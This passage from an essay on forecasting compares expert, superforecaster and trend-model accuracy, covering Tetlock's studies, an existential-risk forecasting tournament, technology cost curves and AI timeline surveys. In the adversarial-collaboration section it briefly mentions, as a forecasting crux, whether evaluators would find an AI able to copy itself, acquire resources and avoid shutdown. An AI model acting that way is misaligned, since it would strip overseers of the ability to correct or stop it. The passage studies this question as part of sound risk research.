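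Unlike most of the others, the carbon dioxide forecast also has a usable baseline. The concentration in 1972 was about 327 parts per million and rising by roughly 1 a year, so a straight line would have given 355 for 2000. The forecaster missed by 10 and the line by 15, which is a small sign of skill. No similar calculation is possible for the forecasts of human hibernation or crewless tanks. Muehlhauser suggests that a poll of educated people at the time would have served as a baseline, but he seldom found one.

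Few of the old forecasters gave probabilities, so the scorers had to interpret their wording. Mullins's rules treat "likely", "probably" and "will" as the same prediction, and discard statements that something "could" happen. A forecaster who thought something 65% likely is therefore penalized as much for being wrong as one who was certain. Mullins had neither the time nor the information to verify 43% of the forecasts that were clear enough to score, and nobody knows whether those would have done better or worse than the rest.

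The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. Muehlhauser found that even the most famous exercises usually had no plan for checking the results, and as far as he could tell, nobody involved ever checked them. Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this problem by asking everyone the same precisely worded questions and announcing in advance that the answers will be scored.

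## Forecasting tournaments between experts and generalists

### Tetlock's political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His 284 participants made their living by commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and they gave him about 82,000 probability estimates. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government's debt rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert divided 100% among them. Most questions resolved within one, three or five years. Participants answered questions inside and outside their specialty, so Tetlock could see how much specialist knowledge helped.

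Specialist expertise helped very little in the forecasts studied in Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields on the same questions. For changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators, they also had trouble beating a rule that extrapolated past frequencies. People often summarise the book as showing that experts forecast no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) reject that summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They add that the book didn't show that forecasting more than five years ahead is futile, because it had no data bearing directly on the question.

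The experts' accuracy depended more on how they thought than on what they knew. Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big theory, from foxes, who draw on many ideas and tolerate the contradictions between them. Foxes were more accurate than hedgehogs but less accurate than formal statistical models. Hedgehogs did worst on longer-range questions about their own specialty, perhaps because the more they knew, the more support they could find for their theory. Luu saw the same habit in the unsuccessful futurists he studied. The foxes' advantage over hedgehogs isn't clear evidence for the outside view, since a fox may combine several inside views of one case.

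In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked a few participants for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, which he could score in 2022. He asked which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The specialists were clearly more accurate on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 for the others (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, while the others were wrong 45% of the time. The specialists even beat a rule that used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known beforehand. They had no advantage on borders, where they scored 0.097 against 0.092.

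A bomb programme takes years and leaves evidence that a specialist can learn to recognise, which may explain the difference. But the exercises were small and hurried. Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 took part in 1997. They spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance.

The same data show how people go wrong when they stretch a forecast over a longer period. If an event has probability f in each period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening at least once in T periods is:

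P = 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A 10% chance in five years therefore implies a 41% chance in 25 years (1 − 0.9⁵). Most people whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists' estimates came closest to the formula.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, began a four-year contest in forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered a team of online volunteers, the Good Judgment Project. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) describes how they identified the most accurate 2% of some 5,000 volunteers. Tetlock and Mellers put these first superforecasters into teams to share information and criticise each other's reasoning.

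According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), the project won easily, even against intelligence analysts. Ezra Karger, an economist who works with Tetlock, is more cautious, saying in an interview published as *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that ordinary people were as accurate as experts, or perhaps more so, in some domains. Combining forecasts also improved accuracy. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives an error score of 0.146 for the superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of regular forecasters.

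The Good Judgment Project's main addition to Tetlock's earlier work was evidence that some generalists are reliably good at forecasting. But they showed this on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be, usually within a year or so. They had repeated practice and quick feedback, which people making forecasts for 2100 don't get.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

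From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock and Karger help to run, brought superforecasters and experts together to forecast threats to humanity up to 2100. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or risks to human survival in general. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results.

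The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams made up of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers then merged the teams so that each contained both. Finally, each team saw another team's forecasts and could revise its own. Participants wrote out their reasons throughout, producing more than five million words.

The organisers set money aside to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. They also gave prizes to participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. Rewards paid in 2100 would be too distant to motivate forecasters, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the distant questions, paying forecasters more the closer they came to predicting what the experts and superforecasters would say. In an earlier experiment with 1,500 members of the public, this method improved short-run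 forecasts about as much as paying for accuracy did. Whether it improves forecasts for 2100 is unknown, and the published medians are mostly of participants' own beliefs, for which they were not directly paid.

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
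| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Natural causes, such as an asteroid, cause extinction | 0.004% | 0.0043% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

In the rows on AI and nuclear weapons, the experts are specialists in the row's subject. "Extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000.

The experts put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the superforecasters did, but the two groups agreed almost exactly on the risk from natural causes, so the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. Anyone can calculate the frequency of asteroid impacts from the long record of past ones. AI has no such record, so the forecasters had to rely on their own models or on a disputed reference class.

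The groups also disagreed less about when the technology would arrive than about its effects. In *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, Hadshar reports that the median arrival date for an advanced AI system was 2046 among AI experts and 2060 among superforecasters. Among other requirements, the system had to pass a two-hour conversation test with a sceptical judge. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave less than 3%.

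Neither figure is very solid. Only five AI experts answered the growth question in the tournament, and when 23 answered it in a later survey, their median was 5%. In the same survey, the superforecasters gave this growth a 3% chance by 2100 and a 3.8% chance by 2070, which is inconsistent because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

Estimates of small probabilities are particularly sensitive to how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates. After the researchers showed them the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. Some people had apparently picked the lowest number on offer to mean "very unlikely". Karger had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters, who are more used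 to probabilities, so it is unclear how much their estimates would change.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Months of argument, with cash prizes for persuasion, had little effect on the forecasts. Between the first and last stages, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this narrowing, because news about AI safety during the tournament may have reassured some of the experts.

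Dropouts also make the comparison less clear, since 51% of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Karger thinks those who left would not have changed their forecasts much, but nobody can check this.

The discussions varied in quality. In some, an expert cited the risk estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that these were only one philosopher's opinion. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement complained that the discussions were typed, that most people were anonymous, and that an answer could take more than a week. One had wanted to set up calls. The experiment therefore didn't settle whether better discussions could have resolved the disagreement.

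Recruitment may have widened the gap. Both groups were volunteers, and about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and the questions wouldn't be enjoyable, so the least worried superforecasters may be missing from the results.

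*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of research against the danger of engineered pandemics, treats the tournament's forecasts as the gold standard for biological catastrophe. Its conclusions depend heavily on whether it uses the experts' or the superforecasters' numbers. On AI, however, the two groups agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Hadshar notes that both gave AI the largest share when they had to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks.

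### The score in 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, well within what chance could produce.

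Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The questions covered three standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Another question was when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

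| Outcome | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts gave these outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, which is evidence that knowing the field helped. But the four outcomes are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all reflect the same surprise, the rapid improvement of large language models. The experts' forecasts were also poor in absolute terms. On the Olympiad, their forecast has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' has 0.95, both far worse than the score for a forecast of 50%.

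Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress, and the experts' error was larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

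In each of these examples, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture. An expert who follows a technology closely can see how it might improve, as Kahneman's textbook team could see how to write the next chapter. Whether the improvement arrives on time also depends on many other things, including money and construction. The two groups therefore probably have different strengths even though they tied overall, and the tie does not show that expertise makes no difference on individual questions.

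Experts and superforecasters both beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. That would put a typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule's good score must have come from questions like these, because the rule would have missed AI's improvement on the MATH benchmark after 2022. A rule can win a tournament this way and still be useless for predicting a sudden transformation.

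The median of many forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but none that they beat trend extrapolation. A median also can't correct an error that nearly all forecasters share, and in 2022 nearly all of them expected AI to progress more slowly than it did.

### Eight weeks on one disagreement

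One objection to the tournament was that participants had covered too many subjects to understand each other's views on AI. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 experts who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

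Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's small shift was partly due to outside events. Three of its six members who lowered their estimates said that politicians and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest model.

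The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Their expectations for the next few years don't explain much of it either. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that, on average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

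The figure is so small partly because the sceptics didn't expect to see the evidence that would change their minds. According to Karger, they gave such a finding about a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. If their probabilities are consistent, not seeing it can lower their estimate only to about 0.09%, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%.

Over longer periods, the two groups' forecasts were close. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The worried group gave a 40% chance of a wider range of disasters, including a collapse in human wellbeing, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics'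 was 2450.

The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, who drove many large mammals to extinction. Like Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008, the participants had no agreed way to choose between these reference classes. The worried group also trusted long chains of theoretical argument more, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. Eight weeks of discussion clarified these differences but gave neither side a reason to abandon its starting point.

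### From next year to 2100

In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who were most accurate about 2025 did not agree about 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not reliably more or less worried about AI than the others.

This is mostly because the worried and unworried had made similar short-run forecasts, and it isn't evidence that they are equally right. When Karger's team compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, their median short-run forecasts hardly differed. If two people both expect a certain test score in 2025, we can't tell from the score which of them is right about extinction.

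Forecasters with good short-run records also disagree about AI's future. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a team with an excellent record in forecasting competitions, gave a 31% chance that AI able to pass a demanding conversation test would exist by 2030. The tournament's superforecasters had given 1% to a related event, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definitions differ, and ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts, but the gap is still very large for people with similar credentials. Superforecasters don't always expect slower progress than experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a later survey in which superforecasters expected AI to match their own forecasting by 2028, two years earlier than experts did.

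A single disaster can also reverse a ranking of forecasters based on ordinary years. In 1997, Tetlock's nuclear specialists gave lower chances of a nuclear war than the other participants did. No war happened, so the specialists earned an average Brier score of 0.01 on those questions, against 0.06 for the others (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

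Even the outcome in 2100 would provide little evidence about whether superforecasters or experts were better at forecasting extinction from AI. The superforecasters give humanity a 99.62% chance of avoiding it, and the experts give 97%. No one could score the forecasts if humanity went extinct, and survival would favour the superforecasters by a ratio of only 0.9962 to 0.97, or about 1.03 to 1.

A good short-run record still shows that a person handles probabilities carefully, looks up frequencies and revises a forecast when the facts change. The public's poor scores suggest that many people lack these habits. The habits are useful for any part of a long forecast that resembles questions the person has answered before, such as how much companies will spend on computing next year. They are a much weaker reason to trust that person's view of whether a machine far more capable than people would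 be dangerous.

The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. The results will show whether forecasters who were accurate over two or three years stay accurate over eight, and whether the AI experts keep the advantage they had on the first four AI outcomes. So far, extrapolating the current trend has been the hardest method for both groups to beat.

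## Statistical trend models tested against expert estimates

Costs are good for testing trend extrapolation because many price records go back decades. A researcher can set aside the later years of a record, predict them from the earlier years using a fixed rule, and measure the error. For a few energy technologies, researchers have also tested expert forecasts and trend rules against the same costs, which Mullins could not do with her archive of old forecasts.

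### Two rules for falling costs

Moore's law was originally about transistors, but in its general form it is the rule that a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Theodore Wright proposed a different rule, now called Wright's law, in 1936 after studying the cost of aircraft. Under his rule, cost falls by the same percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made.

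Moore's law: cost after t years = cost today × (1 − r)ᵗ

Wright's law: cost after n doublings = cost today × (1 − L)ⁿ

Suppose the cost of solar panels falls by 10% a year while cumulative production doubles every three years. Cost then falls by 27% with each doubling (1 − 0.9³). Moore's law, which projects the yearly fall, and Wright's law, which projects the fall per doubling, give the same forecast as long as production keeps doubling every three years. If it began to double every two years, Wright's law would imply a fall of 27% every two years, or about 15% a year, while Moore's law would still imply 10%.

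Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these rules and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They repeatedly fitted each rule to the early part of a record and used it to forecast the rest. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules. A rule that combined time and cumulative production fitted past costs well but forecast later ones so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

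The test also favored Wright's law, which estimates cost from production, by supplying actual production figures that a real forecaster would have to predict. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two rules usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little confidence to either forecast.

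These models perform alike because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, as in the solar example. The data therefore can't show whether making more of something lowers its cost, since lower prices could also be raising production. Some of the best evidence comes from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they needed them, not because prices had fallen. According to Our World in Data, prices fell as production experience grew, then fell more slowly once the war ended.

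### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a Moore's-law forecast is likely to be. They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift, which means that it changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so if a shortage raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost.

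The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends it for τ years. One source of error is the shocks still to come. Each has variance K², and the variances of independent shocks add up, giving K²τ. The forecaster may also have misjudged the drift, because the average of m past changes contains an error with variance K²/m. Extending the line for τ years multiplies that error by τ, and so multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

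variance of the log error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.1, meaning that costs typically stray from the trend by about 10% a year, and the forecaster has ten years of data. For a forecast ten years ahead, the variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.45, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.6 (e^0.45). About two-thirds of outcomes should lie between the forecast divided by 1.6 and the forecast multiplied by 1.6.

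| Years ahead | Variance from future shocks | Variance from misjudging the drift | Typical error factor | Factor if shocks are correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

When the forecast period is longer than the data record, most of the error comes from misjudging the drift. The typical error in a thirty-year forecast is a factor of 3.0 with ten years of data, and would be 2.2 with thirty. Some trends are steep enough for a forecast to be useful even with an error of a factor of three. If the logarithm of a cost falls by 0.1 a year, the cost after thirty years should be about a twentieth of today's, with a typical range from a seventh to a sixtieth.

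Farmer and Lafond tested their formula on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, each made from only six years of prices. The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large, probably because better-than-average years tend to follow one another, so shocks build up instead of cancelling out. The last column of the table allows for this correlation, using the amount that best matched the observed errors. The good match is therefore weaker evidence for the formula, although a single number had to fit twenty horizons. The test forecasts looked no more than twenty years ahead, so the thirty-year row assumes that the formula continues to hold.

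Their data may also help explain why Albright's judges found computing forecasts so much more accurate than others. Transistor costs were noisier than most, with a K of 0.24, but they fell so quickly that a typical shock amounted to only about six months of progress. For solar panels it was a year and a half, and for aluminium about four years. A forecaster can therefore make a large error in the price of transistors and still be nearly right about when a product will become cheap enough to be common.

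### Experts and trend models on the same costs

The most direct comparison is *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021). Expert elicitation is a structured survey in which specialists give a range of possible values and say how likely they are. The study compared forecasts that start from various past years with actual costs in 2019, at most ten years later. *How reliable are future energy technology cost forecasts?*, from the European Commission's research news service CORDIS, lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, a machine that uses electricity to make hydrogen from water. The four statistical models predicted costs from either time or the amount of equipment installed.

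The models did better than the experts. Their medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained it much more often. The experts' ranges were too narrow, like those of the people who guessed air distances for Kahneman and Tversky. But the median forecasts from both methods were too high for five of the six technologies, because costs fell faster than either the experts or past data had suggested. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, driven by government policies and social and market forces.

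This is better evidence against expert forecasts than Mullins's 16% success rate, because the experts weren't answering harder questions than the models. But the sample is small, and its six technologies amount to fewer than six independent tests because they come from one industry and one decade and were all affected by the same policies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the researchers themselves warn against concluding that models do better in all or most cases.

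Wind specialists made a similar mistake. According to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, costs fell much faster between surveys in 2015 and 2020 than the specialists had predicted. In 2020, they expected future costs to be about half what the 2015 survey had implied. Such a large revision suggests that the original ranges did not allow enough for steep cost declines. Social pressure may be partly to blame. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk being "laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that fast.

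Experts can also be too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond mention that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. Solar costs had been falling for years and nuclear costs had been rising, so in both cases the forecasters seem to have given the existing trend too little weight.

### Solar power

In 1956 a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and by 2013 it cost $0.82. Forecasters knew about this fall but kept predicting that it would slow sharply. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which are large computer models of the economy and climate that help governments compare policies.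 The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and every projection was below 6%, but costs actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, but at the actual rate it cost $20.

Many of the models combine trends with judgement. They contain Wright's law, but their builders add a floor that the cost can never fall below and a limit on how quickly panels can be installed. Without such limits, a model may project implausibly fast growth in solar power. But the limits were guesses, and they all made solar power look more expensive. Actual costs have since fallen below several of the floors. The builders call their results projections, not forecasts, so it is a little unfair to score them as forecasts, though governments have relied on them in setting policy.

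Farmer and Lafond's own solar forecast did better. From a 2013 price of $0.82 and a decline of about 10% a year, their method gives a median forecast of about $0.30 for 2023. The actual price that summer was $0.22, according to pv magazine's *Empirical approach shows PV is getting cheaper than all the forecasters expect* (2023), or roughly $0.17 in 2013 dollars. The forecast was too high by a factor of about 1.8, within the typical error of 2.1 that their formula gives for solar over ten years. Both the forecast and its margin of error were reasonable, though the forecast and actual prices may not measure quite the same thing.

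Projections have improved since then but remain cautious. *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies and more than 150 scenarios and found that most cost projections for 2050 were close to today's costs. In 2015 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory projected that a large solar plant would cost about $1,500 per kilowatt in 2050. By 2024 it had lowered this to $700, but the global average had already reached about $500 by the end of 2023. The gap is partly due to location, since this compares an American projection with a world average. Battery costs were also below most projections for 2030. Offshore wind was the exception, with projections close to actual costs.

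The review is weaker evidence for trend models than it first appears. Only a handful of the studies explained how they made their forecasts, and nearly all of those used a learning curve (Wright's law). Their forecasts were wrong because they started from old prices or assumed that costs would fall too little with each doubling of cumulative production. A trend model can produce forecasts as pessimistic as a cautious expert's if its user chooses cautious inputs.

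Forecasting the price of solar panels is also easier than forecasting which kind will dominate the market. According to pv magazine's *Predicting the solar future* (2024), the solar industry's own technology roadmap is much more accurate two years ahead than ten. Patents held back one promising improvement, while high production costs and scarce materials slowed another. Forecasters who take an inside view have to predict each of these setbacks, while those who extrapolate the price trend don't, because manufacturers can usually cut costs in some other way when one design stalls.

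### Where trend models break

The most basic problem with trend models is a lack of data. Molecular assemblers, for example, have never been sold, so they have no price history to fit a line to. For many emerging technologies, experts are the only source of a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, a 2026 study, offers a partial solution for new kinds of geothermal plant. Experts rate how complex each design is, and the study then uses data on older technologies to estimate how fast designs of that kind will improve. The experts only have to describe the designs, which they are well placed to do, rather than guess prices decades ahead.

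Another problem is that trends change. The cost of building American coal plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of rocket launches, found that launch costs began to fall faster around 2010, which someone who fitted a curve in 2009 would have missed. Its central forecast is that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040, but this assumes the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year.

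Farmer and Lafond's margins of error allow for ordinary changes of trend, because their data include some, but not for a kind of change that no technology in the data has been through, such as Yudkowsky's example of much faster minds taking over chip design. A forecaster could still extend the trend line, but the error formula would no longer show how reliable the forecast was.

Growth in the use of a technology is especially likely to change pace, because it must slow as the market fills up. Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy and forecast that it would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. That will be far too high, since solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Their forecast of solar panel prices, which used much the same reasoning, was nearly right. Wagenvoort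 (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, tries to improve forecasts of growth with curves that rise quickly and then level off, and finds biases in the standard ways of fitting them.

A trend can also continue while the quantity it measures becomes less important. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* covers only the panel, not installation or the rest of the system. Those other costs have fallen more slowly, and as solar power spreads, the cost of storing energy for the night matters more. So someone could forecast panel prices perfectly and still be wrong about when solar power will replace coal.

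### Choosing what to extrapolate

A trend model is an outside view because it doesn't use details of how a solar cell works. Farmer and Lafond's version also relies on other technologies to justify its margin of error, much as Fox relied on other curriculum teams for his estimate of seven to ten years. But choosing what to plot requires a theory of what drives progress, as it did for Vinge's hardware curve.

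One such decision is whether to predict costs from time or from production. Subsidising solar panels will make them cheaper sooner if Wright's law describes the cause, but not if Moore's law does. The forecaster also has to decide whose production counts. Suppose Western companies have made 1 gigawatt of electrolysers and Chinese companies 7, and that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production. Western companies then make another gigawatt. If they learn only from their own experience, their costs fall by 20%, because their production has doubled. If all companies learn from each other, costs fall by only about 4%, because total production has grown by an eighth. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that reasonable choices of this kind lead to very different forecasts for electrolysers, even with the same rate of improvement per doubling.

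The choice of starting year also affects a trend forecast. Ray Kurzweil forecast solar capacity by assuming regular doublings. Fortune (2020) calculates that this gave 448 gigawatts for 2019 with one baseline year, or 1,120 for 2020 with another. The International Energy Agency's figures at the time were 633 for 2019 and 770 for 2020, so the first forecast was too low and the second too high.

The reference class may also overrepresent technologies whose costs fall. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They chose these using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had, so their test somewhat overstates the method's accuracy. Even the original 66 may not be typical. About 80% of them were improving, yet Way and colleagues, who include Farmer, write that the inflation-adjusted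 costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. One of their examples is carbon capture at power plants and factories, whose cost has not fallen in fifty years of commercial use.

Before extrapolating a trend, a forecaster has to judge whether a technology is more like solar panels or carbon capture. This is easy with a long price record, but for a new technology it requires understanding how people will build and improve it. People who extrapolate the time horizons of AI systems or the growth of world output must also choose what to measure and which past period to extrapolate from.

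## What AI researchers and other forecasters expected, and what happened

Until recently, people forecasting human-level AI had no historical trend comparable to solar panel prices to extrapolate, so most named a year without one, and some of those years have passed. Researchers have since surveyed thousands of AI specialists, and by late 2026 enough short-range forecasts had reached their target dates to compare the accuracy of specialists, superforecasters, company leaders and the public.

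### Dates named between 1950 and 2012

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human mental abilities. To make the dates comparable, Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the date given by the median member of a group. Vague wording required more judgement, since someone who wrote in 1970 that AI would arrive "within thirty years" might have meant 2000 or some time around 1985.

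Armstrong and Sotala found that the dates experts predicted were commonly fifty years apart. When two predictions differ by that much, at least one must be off by 25 years or more.

Armstrong and Sotala also used the collection to test two popular sayings. The first is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. Of the 55 predictions for which the forecaster's life expectancy could be estimated, only 12 gave dates within five years of the expected death. The second saying, that AI is always 15 to 25 years away, had more support. By their count, 21 of 62 expert dates (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert dates (39%) were 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Fifteen dates had already passed without such a machine, and those forecasters had favoured much the same range.

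"Always" is still an exaggeration, since about two-thirds of the dates fell outside the range. Grace also traced the similarity between experts and non-experts to a spreadsheet mistake, so these counts can't show that expertise made no difference. A steady twenty-year wait doesn't prove bias either. If AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year, and nobody learns anything that changes that figure, the date by which it has even odds of arriving is always about twenty years away (1 − 0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%). The failed predictions do show that confident dates from this period were very unreliable.

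### Surveys of AI researchers

A collection of published predictions leaves out people who saw no reason to publish one, probably including many who thought AI was centuries off, but a survey can reach them. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. The number of participants rose from 738 in 2022 to 2,778 in 2023 because the organisers extended the survey from two publication venues to six.

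The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each participant gave three years, each with a probability that HLMI would arrive by then. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the average curve reached 50% at 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

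The expected wait for AI shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24, so the predicted date was not simply slipping by a year every year. Most of the change came in the year when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared.

It is hard to say what the researchers learned that year to justify moving the HLMI date by 13 years. In both surveys, the organisers also asked about 32 narrower tasks. The dates for those moved earlier by only one year on average, and eleven moved later. These tasks are parts of HLMI, so the much larger change in the HLMI date suggests that it partly reflects a general mood about AI.

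### How the wording moved the date

The organisers asked a separate group of 774 participants a very similar question, about when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their 50% date was 2116, almost seventy years after the date for tasks, even though an occupation is made up of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. In 2022 the 50% date for occupations had been 2164.

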